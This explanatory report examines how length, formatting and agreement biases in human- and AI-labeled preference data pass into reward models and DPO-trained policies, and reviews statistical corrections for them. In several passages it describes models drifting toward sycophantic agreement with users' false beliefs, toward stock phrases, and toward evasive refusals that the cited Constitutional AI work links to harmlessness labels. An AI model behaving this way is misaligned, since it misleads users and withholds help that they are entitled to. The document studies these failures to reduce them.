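# Biases in AI-labeled and human-labeled preference data

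## How people and AI judges produce preference labels

A large language model gets most of its training from predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. It can then continue a document but is not yet very good at answering questions, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response was better. This record is called a preference label, and a collection of prompts, response pairs and labels is a preference dataset. Comparisons are popular because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods, that it is far easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

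The first preference labels were human labels, made by paid annotators, experts or ordinary chatbot users. Many are now AI labels, made by an LLM judge, which is a language model that a developer prompts to compare or score responses. Both kinds of labeler can prefer a response for reasons other than its substance, such as its length, its bullet points or its agreement with the user. Length, list formatting and tone are surface features because they can change while the substance stays the same. A surface preference is the effect of such a feature on the labeler's choice when the rest of the response is equal.

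### From a comparison to a trained model

Human labeling usually runs through a vendor. Lambert gives the example of a small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The labeler converses with a model, sees two candidate responses, and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. The training code then keeps only which response the labeler preferred.

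The usual next step is to fit a reward model, a model that gives any response a numerical score. The link between scores and labels is a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, base their work on it. In compact notation it reads:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

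Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeler prefers $y_1$. The score of a response $y$ to the prompt is $r(x,y)$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, where $e \approx 2.718$, turns the score difference $r_1 - r_2$ into the probability that the labeler prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change it.

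The developer fits the reward model by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. This makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. The calculation uses the labeler's choice but not the reason for it. Suppose labelers picked the longer of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time. The best fit scores the longer response about 0.4 points higher, whether the labelers valued the extra content or just liked the look of it.

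The reward model then trains the policy, which is the language model being improved. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is only accurate for responses similar to those it was trained on. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people provide the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI does.

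Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the best possible policy under the penalized objective has an exact formula in terms of the reward. Turned round, that formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, since only differences count there, and what remains is a loss that involves only the policy $\pi$ and its frozen starting point $\pi_0$:

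$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ measures how much more probable the response $y$ has become since training began. Each training step raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, with a stronger push on pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. The policy therefore learns a surface preference in the labels directly, without a separate scoring model that people could inspect.

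### From human labels to AI labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made the first prominent use of AI preference labels. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 comparisons from a language model for harmlessness. The model received a conversation, two responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles drawn at random, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. The team used the probability that the model gave to each letter as a soft label, such as 0.8 for one response and 0.2 for the other. Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

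The paper also contains early signs of surface preferences in both human and AI labels. Annotators in an earlier project had chosen the more harmless response, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that." The policy trained with AI labels was almost never evasive, but when over-trained it added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. This is hard to attribute to the AI labels alone, because a policy can over-exploit any reward model.

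A year later at Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing human preference datasets and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label the same response pairs. The order of the responses affected the model's judgments, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a policy. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy to the starting model 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for the RLHF policy. These differences between the two policies were not statistically significant. In the harmlessness test, 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses were harmless, compared with 76% of the RLHF policy's. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as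 human labels.

These results did a lot to make AI labels credible, but they reveal little about style, because evaluators can like two policies equally often for different reasons. The policies trained on AI and human labels both wrote longer responses than the starting model, and both still beat it after Lee and colleagues corrected for length. On a further dataset of Reddit posts, neither policy showed a meaningful improvement after this correction, so length was a problem with both kinds of label there. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model and having the LLM judge score each response during reinforcement learning. On summaries, evaluators preferred this version 60% of the time over one trained with a reward model and a labeler of the same size.

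By October 2023, a small open model could be trained without human preference labels. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used DPO to train a model of 7 billion parameters on GPT-4's ratings. It scored 7.34 on the MT-Bench chat test, ahead of the 6.86 of Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with human feedback. However, GPT-4 also grades MT-Bench, so any preference for surface features that it passed on through the labels would have raised Zephyr's score.

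AI labels are probably now the norm in open and academic work. The leading companies probably use them in their commercial models too, but nobody outside those companies knows in what proportion. Lambert writes in *Lecture 7*, a set of course slides from 2026, that AI feedback "became the default" after some early debate, and puts its cost below one cent per prompt, against $1 to $10 or more for a human label. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes current pipelines as increasingly replacing human labels. Lambert also reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that some recent academic work favors sending hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

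### One prompt through UltraFeedback

The ratings used to train Zephyr came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built with GPT-4 as the only judge. The dataset is old for the field, but researchers still use it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes experiments on Zephyr's paired version, which has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. An invented prompt, "How often should I water a snake plant?", can show how the rating works and where surface preferences affect it.

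**The prompt.** The snake-plant question would be one of 63,967 prompts. According to the dataset card on Hugging Face, about 21,000 come from FLAN, a collection of language-processing tasks, and 20,000 from ShareGPT. Evol-Instruct and UltraChat supply roughly 10,000 each. The remaining 3,000 or so come from TruthfulQA and FalseQA, which Cui and colleagues included to test truthfulness. The mix matters because some prompts leave more room for style than others. Advice on houseplants can be one sentence or a list of tips with headings, while a translated sentence has to be roughly as long as the original.

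Four models, chosen at random from 17, each answer the prompt. The 17 range from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. Each model also receives a hidden instruction, chosen at random from a set suited to the source of the prompt. One of these instructions asks for content that is "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful", which partly requests a tone. The response pool, from which the pairs are drawn, therefore has its own style before any judge sees it.

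If the strong models in the pool also write longer and tidier answers, a reward model may learn to favor that style instead of quality. To reduce this risk, Cui and colleagues included several sizes of model from the same family, so that one style would appear at several levels of quality. This seems to be only a partial remedy, because ratings vary much less within a family than across the pool. Average ratings in a database entry, Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback*, range from 4.50 out of 5 for GPT-4 to 2.60 for Falcon-40B and Pythia-12B, a spread of 1.9 points. The gap is only about 0.5 between the smallest and largest Llama 2 chat models, and 0.7 among the WizardLM models.

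**The ratings.** GPT-4 sees all four responses together and rates each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It works from a written standard for each aspect and gives a reason with each rating. For the snake plant, the results might be these (responses and ratings are all invented):

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
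|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one correct sentence | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |
| B: a greeting and a correct list of five tips | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| C: two correct short paragraphs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| D: long, fluent, and says to water daily | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 |

Response A loses a full point on average for being short. Something similar happened in a real example that Cui and colleagues print, in which a user asked for the general consensus on when to take vitamin D. GPT-4 gave a two-sentence answer 3 out of 5 for instruction-following because it lacked detail, though the user had not asked for detail. It gave a somewhat longer answer 4, with a milder version of the same complaint, and gave the two longest answers 5. The added detail may have been useful enough to deserve the higher scores, or GPT-4 may just favor long answers. We can't tell which from a single rating.

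**The pairs.** Tunstall and colleagues took the response with the highest mean as the winner and one of the other three, at random, as the loser. They avoided always picking the worst response, for the sake of variety and to make the training harder. With the snake plant, B always wins, and the draw decides what the pair can teach. Against D, the main difference is that B is correct. Against C it is mostly formatting, and against A it is length, formatting and a greeting all at once. Averaging has its own effect. A response with full marks on three aspects and 1 out of 5 for truthfulness would also average 4.00, level with the correct one-liner. (Later audits found faults in some of the released scores as well.)

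The reward model or the DPO loss receives the label "B beat A" without the reason for it. A preference for lists does no harm in one pair, but if judges consistently favor lists over 60,000 pairs, training can pick up the pattern. Unsystematic errors, called label noise, don't favor any feature.

To check GPT-4's judgments, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and three other datasets, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. By that measure, GPT-4 was as good a labeler as another student. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether GPT-4 differed from the students at random or mostly by choosing the longer response.

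### What comes from the labeler and what comes from the pool

Replace GPT-4 with a person, and only the rating step changes. The prompts, the pool and the rule for making pairs all stay as they were. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, express this separation by writing the probability of a record in a preference dataset as a product of three parts:

$$\Pr(p) \cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p) \cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

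The first part is the distribution of prompts $p$, the second is the distribution of response pairs $r_A$ and $r_B$ for a given prompt, and the third is the distribution of labels $y$ for a given pair. (Here $r$ is a response, while in the Bradley-Terry formula it is a score.) Only the third part reflects the labeler's tastes, but the second limits what the labels can reveal. If both responses in every pair are bulleted lists, no number of labels will show whether the labeler likes lists. Movva and colleagues call the features that differ within pairs measurable preferences, and the features that predict the labels expressed preferences.

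They found the distinction in two human datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, and the pairs differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these vary in topic and values but are fairly constant in style. PRISM can therefore reveal much about surface preferences that Community Alignment cannot, whoever does the labeling.

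Length statistics are especially easy to misread because they depend on the pairs being compared as well as on the labeler's bias. Consider a labeler whose only bias is to add 0.5 to a response's Bradley-Terry score for every 100 extra words. If the responses in each pair are equal in quality and differ by 20 words, the longer one wins 52.5% of the time, and winners are on average one word longer than losers. If they differ by 200 words, the longer one wins 73% of the time, and winners are on average 92 words longer. Someone who compared only the two averages would wrongly conclude that the second dataset's labeler was far more biased toward length.

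A pool of responses can produce a length gap even if labelers have no preference for length. If the better response is also the longer one in 70% of pairs, a labeler who always picks the better response will pick the longer one 70% of the time. Real pools differ a lot in response length. Cui and colleagues report an average of 305 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response in UltraFeedback, against 95 in Anthropic's human-labeled helpfulness data. Any comparison between those two datasets mixes a difference in labelers with a large difference in the responses they chose from.

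### Two meanings of bias

Papers in this literature use "bias" in two senses and do not always make clear which one they intend. In the first, a labeler is biased if it has any surface preference, so a judge who picks the bulleted version of an otherwise identical answer is biased toward bullets. In the second, which Xia and colleagues define formally, an AI judge is biased whenever its probability of preferring one response to another differs from the human probability. For a single feature, the bias relative to people is the AI labeler's surface preference minus that of people on comparable pairs.

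A surface preference and a bias relative to people can each occur without the other. If adding bullets raises a response's chance of winning by 10 percentage points with both people and an AI judge, the judge has a surface preference but no bias relative to people. If bullets don't affect the judge's choices, it has no surface preference but a bias of minus 10 points relative to people. A developer who wants to reproduce users' choices cares about bias relative to people, while one who wants to reward only substance cares about surface preference. The correction that Xia and colleagues propose uses a small human-labeled set to estimate and subtract the AI judge's departure from human choices. If people like bullets too much, the corrected model should too.

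Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while AI labels are the reverse. Human labels are low in bias in the second sense almost by definition, since people can hardly depart from what people prefer, though paid annotators may well differ from users. Whether human labels are also less biased in the first sense is an open empirical question.

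Training may not reproduce the preferences in the labels exactly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, separates the question of how an AI judge's bias affects later learning from the question of how well the judge matches people. A trained model inherits a surface preference if it gives the surface feature the same weight, relative to quality, as its labels do. It amplifies the preference if it gives the feature more relative weight, and dilutes it if it gives less.

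The words "relative to quality" are needed because label noise can shrink all the weights together. Suppose that in the labels, one unit of quality adds 1.0 on the Bradley-Terry scale and a bulleted list adds 0.3. A reward model with weights of 0.6 on quality and 0.18 on lists has inherited the preference, even though its weight on lists is smaller, because a list still adds as much as 0.3 units of quality. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.3, the model has amplified the preference. Its weight on lists is the same as in the labels, but a list now adds as much as half a unit of quality.

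## What theory predicts when an AI judge's labels train a reward model

One labeler can look more biased than another because of a stronger taste for some surface feature, or just because of less noise. A short formula keeps the two apart. Suppose a labeler compares responses A and B, and A leads by $\Delta q$ in quality and by $\Delta f$ in a surface feature, such as the number of bulleted lists. The labeler picks A with probability

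$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta q + b\,\Delta f}{s}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with $(q + bf)/s$ as the score of a response. Here $b$ is the surface preference in units of quality, so $b = 0.3$ means that one more unit of the feature offsets a loss of 0.3 units of quality. The label noise is $s$, and as it grows, every probability moves toward 50%.

### Same taste, different noise

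The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measured. In this example, people and the AI judge have the same taste, but people's labels are three times as noisy.

| | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Surface preference $b$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Label noise $s$ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of picking the response with one more unit of the feature, at equal quality | 55% | 65% |
| Chance of picking the response with one more unit of quality, at equal $f$ | 66% | 88% |
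| Weight on the feature, $b/s$ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight on quality, $1/s$ | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Feature weight divided by quality weight | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At equal quality, the judge picks the response with more of the feature 65% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time, so the judge's bias relative to people is 10 percentage points. Yet both would give up the same amount of quality for the feature. The rates differ because the judge is more consistent about everything, including quality. Even a judge with a weaker preference for the feature than people have, say $b = 0.2$, would pick that response 60% of the time and look more biased than they do. The fair comparison is therefore the ratio in the last row, which a study can compute only if it also measures how strongly quality affects each labeler.

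Economists studying consumer choice met this problem long before language models. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an argument that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes comes from some consumers' weights all being larger or smaller than others' by the same factor. On that view, some consumers simply choose more randomly than others.

Label noise has different sources in people and AI judges. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a common interpretation of human labels, in which each annotator's verdict is fixed and the randomness comes from differences between annotators. An AI judge's verdict may depend on irrelevant details of the text. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), informal filler words changed about 12% of a Llama judge's verdicts and about 2% of a GPT judge's. So two AI judges can also differ in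 apparent bias because of noise alone.

### When the reward model inherits the preference

Suppose labelers compare one pair many times and pick A with probability $p$. If the reward model predicts $\hat p$, its average loss on the pair is $-p\log\hat p - (1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$, which is smallest when $\hat p = p$. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the predictions match the labelers' probabilities on every pair. The scores must then satisfy

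$$r(A) - r(B) = \frac{\Delta q + b\,\Delta f}{s}$$

The reward model puts a weight of $1/s$ on quality and $b/s$ on the feature. The feature's weight divided by quality's is exactly $b$, so the reward model has learned the judge's preference for the feature. This result requires labels that follow the formula, a reward model that can detect both quality and the feature, and plenty of data.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a related result for sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. They consider pairs in which one response agrees with the belief and the other corrects it. If the labels follow the formula that the reward model fits, the model scores agreeing responses higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of the agreeing response winning are positive. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$,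 which is zero at 50%.) This average can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing response wins 60% of the time against each of nine corrections and 1% of the time against a tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model scores the corrections slightly higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues also allow for labels that the formula doesn't fit perfectly. Suppose all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted probabilities are off by 2 percentage points on average. Their bound then guarantees a lean toward agreement if the labels' average log-odds exceed 0.22. A tilt of 0.6, like the judge's in the table, exceeds this threshold, but people's tilt of 0.2 doesn't.

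Even when a reward model only inherits the labelers' preference for a feature, training on it changes how often the policy produces that feature. Under the penalized objective, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the starting policy writes a list half the time, lists don't affect quality, and $\beta = 0.1$. With the weights from the table, the policy trained on human labels would write lists 88% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 99.8%. This difference again comes only from noise. The AI-trained reward model also rewards quality three times as strongly, so a developer could cancel both effects by tripling $\beta$. Shapira and colleagues use "amplification" for such a rise in frequency. This report calls it inheritance, because the reward model still trades the feature against quality at the labelers' rate.

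### Why more labels from one judge don't help

In the illustration, the AI judge picks the response with the feature 65% of the time when quality is equal. An estimate of that rate has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points with 100 labels and about half a point with 10,000. More labels therefore bring the estimate closer to 65%, not to 50% or to the 55% that people would give.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove two versions of this point in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* The first is that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit recovers apparent quality, $q + bf$ in the notation above. A worse response therefore ranks above a better one whenever $b$ times its lead in the feature exceeds its deficit in quality, and collecting more comparisons does not fix this.

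The second result is that developers cannot estimate a judge's bias from its labels alone and then subtract it. Suppose a response with a list has an apparent quality of 1.3 and one without a list has 1.0. The judge may rate the two equally good and add 0.3 for the list, or it may give no credit for lists and rate the first response as better. Both explanations predict the same labels. Software can still produce an estimate of the bias $b$, but the estimate depends on an assumption built into the program, usually that quality and the feature are unrelated.

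Xu, Zeng and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. When they changed the assumed taste and refitted the qualities, the fit stayed the same to four decimal places, even with 26 times as many comparisons. They then presented the same content in a short and a wordy version and required both versions to have the same quality. With this requirement, the tastes could be told apart from the data, and larger samples increased the difference in log-likelihood from 10.8 to 172.7.

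Correcting for a supposed bias, such as a preference for length, can make results worse if the feature is related to quality. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tend to be better, and correcting for length cut the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. In a controlled test where wordiness was unrelated to quality, the same correction raised the share from 50% to 82% for a Llama judge. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and the feature reached a value between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

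### Amplification: the feature as a stand-in for quality

A reward model may detect bulleted lists more easily than subtle factual errors. If it detects quality poorly, and the better responses in the pool also tend to contain lists, then rewarding lists can lower its training loss, because lists help predict the quality it misses. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

To see how large the effect can be, scale the differences in quality and in the feature so that each has a variance of 1 across pairs, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Suppose the reward model gets only a blurred signal of the quality difference, made up of $\Delta q$ plus random error. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the signal's variance that comes from true quality. A linear regression of $\Delta q + b\,\Delta f$ on the signal and the feature gives these weights:

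$$w_q = \frac{\lambda(1-\rho^2)}{1-\lambda\rho^2}, \qquad w_f = b + \frac{\rho(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda\rho^2}$$

A reward model's logistic fit shrinks both weights by about the same factor, so the ratio $w_f/w_q$ hardly changes. For labels with $b = 0.3$, the ratio works out as follows:

| Correlation of quality and feature, $\rho$ | $\lambda = 1$ (quality fully visible) | $\lambda = 0.8$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
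|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| +0.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.37 |

When quality is fully visible, the reward model learns the labelers' preference for the feature, whatever the feature's correlation with quality. When half of the model's quality signal is error and better responses have more of the feature, the feature's relative weight rises more than fourfold. With the same error and zero correlation, the relative weight still doubles, because the model relies less on its quality signal but can still count lists perfectly. If worse responses have more of the feature, the preference almost disappears (dilution). The ratio in the bottom right cell would be 0.67 even if the labelers had no surface preference ($b = 0$).

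None of these ratios depends on $s$, so if human and AI judges had the same tastes and gave unlimited labels for the same pairs, their labels would lead to the same distortion. With limited data, the noisier human labels may make quality harder to learn while leaving easy features learnable, so they could produce more amplification than AI labels. This is a guess, though it fits an early finding in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that reward models learned little from most training pairs and relied on a minority of easy, length-biased ones.

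Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, reach similar conclusions for DPO. When score differences are small and there is one surface feature, their solution makes the feature's weight proportional to

$$V m_f - C m_q$$

Here $m_f$ and $m_q$ are the winners' average leads over the losers in the feature and in quality. $V$ is the average squared difference in quality, and $C$ is the average product of the two differences. The first term is the direct effect of winners having more of the feature. The second term, which Moya, Semendinger and colleagues call correlation leakage, comes from the link between the feature and quality. They show that the weight is nonzero in almost every case where $m_f$ or $C$ is nonzero. An important exception is when the labels depend only on quality and follow the fitted formula exactly. The winners'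 lead in the feature is then what their lead in quality predicts, so the two terms cancel, which is inheritance with $b = 0$.

All four quantities are averages over the training distribution, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not change the weight. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs with equal quality and different surface features, and choosing each winner by coin flip. They tested this on invented hotels whose quality depended on price, distance and rating, and was correlated with irrelevant details such as lobby size. A model trained with ordinary DPO picked the better hotel 92% of the time on data like its training data, but only 64% when the correlation was reversed. Adding ties raised the second figure to 87% and left the first unchanged.

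The choice of ties also matters. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) picked the ties on which the DPO model's two scores differed most. With 500 of these, accuracy on a similar hotel task with reversed correlations was 92%, compared with 75% for 500 random ties. However, they built the ties by swapping known fields in a hotel profile. It is much harder to change the style of ordinary prose and be sure its quality hasn't changed.

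Correcting for one feature at a time may also not be enough. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models typically rely on several correlated surface features that each carry some information about quality, and suppressing one makes the model rely more on the others. The regression above suggests why. If quality is hard to detect and length can no longer serve as a clue, lists or a confident tone become more useful. The paper also cites experiments in which two ways of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled errors on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response.

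### Dilution: pooling labelers with different tastes

Now suppose several labelers share the work, and labeler $k$ supplies a share $a_k$ of the labels. For small differences between responses, the pooled labels behave roughly like those of a single labeler with surface preference

$$b_{\text{pool}} \approx \frac{\sum_k a_k\, b_k / s_k}{\sum_k a_k / s_k}$$

If two equally noisy labelers have preferences of 0.6 and 0, the reward model learns a preference of 0.3. If their preferences are +0.3 and −0.3, it learns 0. In both cases, the reward model learns the preference in the pooled labels, which is weaker than the strongest individual preference.

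When human and AI labels are mixed, the formula gives less noisy labelers more influence. For example, the judge from the first illustration ($b = 0.3$, $s = 0.5$) could be combined with people who have the same noise as before ($s = 1.5$) but no preference for the feature. With half the labels from each, the learned preference is about 0.23, above the simple average of 0.15. With 20% human labels, it is 0.28.

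*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves an exact result for larger differences. A Bradley-Terry model fit to pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, which is each response's average chance of beating the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the underlying identity to Zermelo and notes that training then shifts the policy toward responses with high Borda counts. Because a response's chance of winning can't exceed 100%, an intense dislike of lists counts no more than a mild but perfectly consistent one.

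The 55% in the first illustration could come from people who all have the same slight preference, or from a population in which 55% always pick the feature and 45% always avoid it. The reward model can't distinguish these cases. Differences in taste among human annotators may partly cancel out, but a single AI judge applies one taste to the whole dataset. A dataset labeled by one person would have the same problem.

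Pooling several AI judges helps only if their biases differ. Xu, Zeng and colleagues estimated how strongly 15 judges favored wordy answers, using answers designed so that quality was unrelated to wordiness. The estimates were positive for 13 judges and ranged from +1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B to nearly zero for the strongest models, so a panel of cheap judges would probably keep much of the shared bias. Pooling can also go wrong when some judges are noisier than others. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge a multiplier on score differences, equivalent to $1/s$. In the paper's simulations, a fit that ignored differences in noise between judges became "more confidently wrong" as data grew. The paper's own fit avoids this, but it assumes that all the judges share one underlying ranking, so a bias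 common to the judges would become part of that ranking.

### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Since AI labels alone can't reveal the judge's bias, a correction needs outside information. The framework that Xia and colleagues published in February 2026 gets it from people. It starts from $N$ pairs with AI labels and a smaller set of $n$ pairs that have both a human label and an AI label. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the person prefers the first response in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat z_i$ be the same for the AI judge. Their first method, Debiased Direct Preference Optimization (DDPO), minimizes

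$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair with the given label. The first sum is DPO on the AI labels. The second estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss, and the method subtracts it. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for differences between the two response pools. It is the probability that the AI-labeled pool's policy would produce the two responses, divided by the probability that the human-labeled pool's policy would.

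A little algebra shows what the correction does. Write $u_i$ for the policy's implied score difference between the two responses, $\beta[h(y_1) - h(y_2)]$ in the notation of DPO. Switching a label from 0 to 1 changes the DPO loss by exactly $-u_i$, so the objective equals

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human}} w_i\,(\hat z_i - z_i)\,u_i$$

The correction pushes the policy away from the judge's choice on pairs where the person and the judge disagree, and has no effect on pairs where they agree.

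In the first illustration, the judge picks the response with the feature 65% of the time at equal quality and people pick it 55% of the time, so $\hat z_i - z_i$ averages 0.10 when the first response has the feature. DPO on the AI labels alone would give $\sigma(u) = 0.65$, or $u = 0.6$. The correction moves this to $\sigma(u) = 0.55$, or $u = 0.2$, which is what human labels would have given. It also cuts the weight on quality from 2.0 to 0.67. The ratio of $u$ to the weight on quality stays at 0.3 because the judge and people have the same taste, and the correction only reproduces the noise in human labels.

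Xia and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the reward lost relative to the best policy is at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right)$$

Here $v$ measures the complexity of the set of policies that training can reach, $\nu$ is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, and $\lVert\hat w - w\rVert$ is the error in the estimated weights. The middle term shows the benefit of a good judge, since if the labels disagree on 10% of pairs, each human label is as effective as ten. The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that some reachable policy matches the human reward, and that $v$ is finite. It also assumes that the weights and the starting policy's probability for any response are at least $\epsilon$.

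The second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula. It builds on an earlier method that directly maximizes a policy's chance of beating the starting policy, minus the usual penalty. At each step, the policy writes new responses and the AI judge estimates how often they beat responses from the starting policy. DIPO then subtracts an estimate of the judge's error:

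$$\hat P_{\text{DIPO}}(\pi) = \hat P_{\text{AI}}(\pi) - \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{\text{human}} (\hat z_i - z_i)\,\big(\omega_i^{(1)} - \omega_i^{(2)}\big)$$

The weight $\omega_i^{(1)}$ is large when the first response is likely under the current policy and the second is likely under the starting policy, relative to their probabilities under the policy that generated the human-labeled pairs. The weight $\omega_i^{(2)}$ is defined the same way with the responses swapped. Disagreements therefore count most on responses like those the current policy generates. In practice, the method clips extreme weights.

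DIPO needs enough overlap between the policies to keep these weights bounded, and the reachable policies must include the best one. Errors in the judge and errors in the estimated response probabilities enter the main bias term only as a product, so two errors of 10% contribute about 1%. If the response probabilities are known exactly, this term is zero even with a biased judge. Xia and colleagues also prove that DIPO reaches the lowest possible variance when AI labels vastly outnumber human ones. But this proof assumes that the judge's error shrinks toward zero as the data grow, so it doesn't cover a judge with a fixed preference that people don't share.

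### Results on sentiment, summaries and dialogue

For their main experiments, Xia and colleagues took a dataset with reference labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, and restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. In the sentiment task, a 125-million-parameter model had to continue a film review positively. The other two tasks were summarizing forum posts and answering single questions, mostly with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates against the starting model for sentiment and against the datasets' own responses for the other tasks. Where they tested two randomness settings, the table shows results for the lower one.

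| Method and task | Starting model | No correction | With correction | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, sentiment | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| DDPO, summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| DDPO, dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| DIPO, sentiment | – | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| DIPO, summaries | 53.5% | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| DIPO, dialogue | 48.6% | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |

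DDPO closed between 77% and 92% of the gap between uncorrected training and training on correct labels. DIPO closed between 29% and 46%, despite its stronger theoretical guarantees. The results aren't directly comparable, since DIPO made only one pass through the data and used different reference labels. DIPO+, a variant that gives human labels extra weight, reached 77.6% on summaries. An uncorrected offline version of the underlying method also did slightly better than DIPO there, at 73.1%.

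These experiments show that a human sample can repair very noisy labels, but they provide little evidence about a judge with a bias toward lists, because random flips don't favor any kind of response. Flipping 40% of labels at random reduces an 80% chance of winning to 56%, and it shrinks the effects of both quality and surface features. For small differences between responses, the ratio of the two weights doesn't change.

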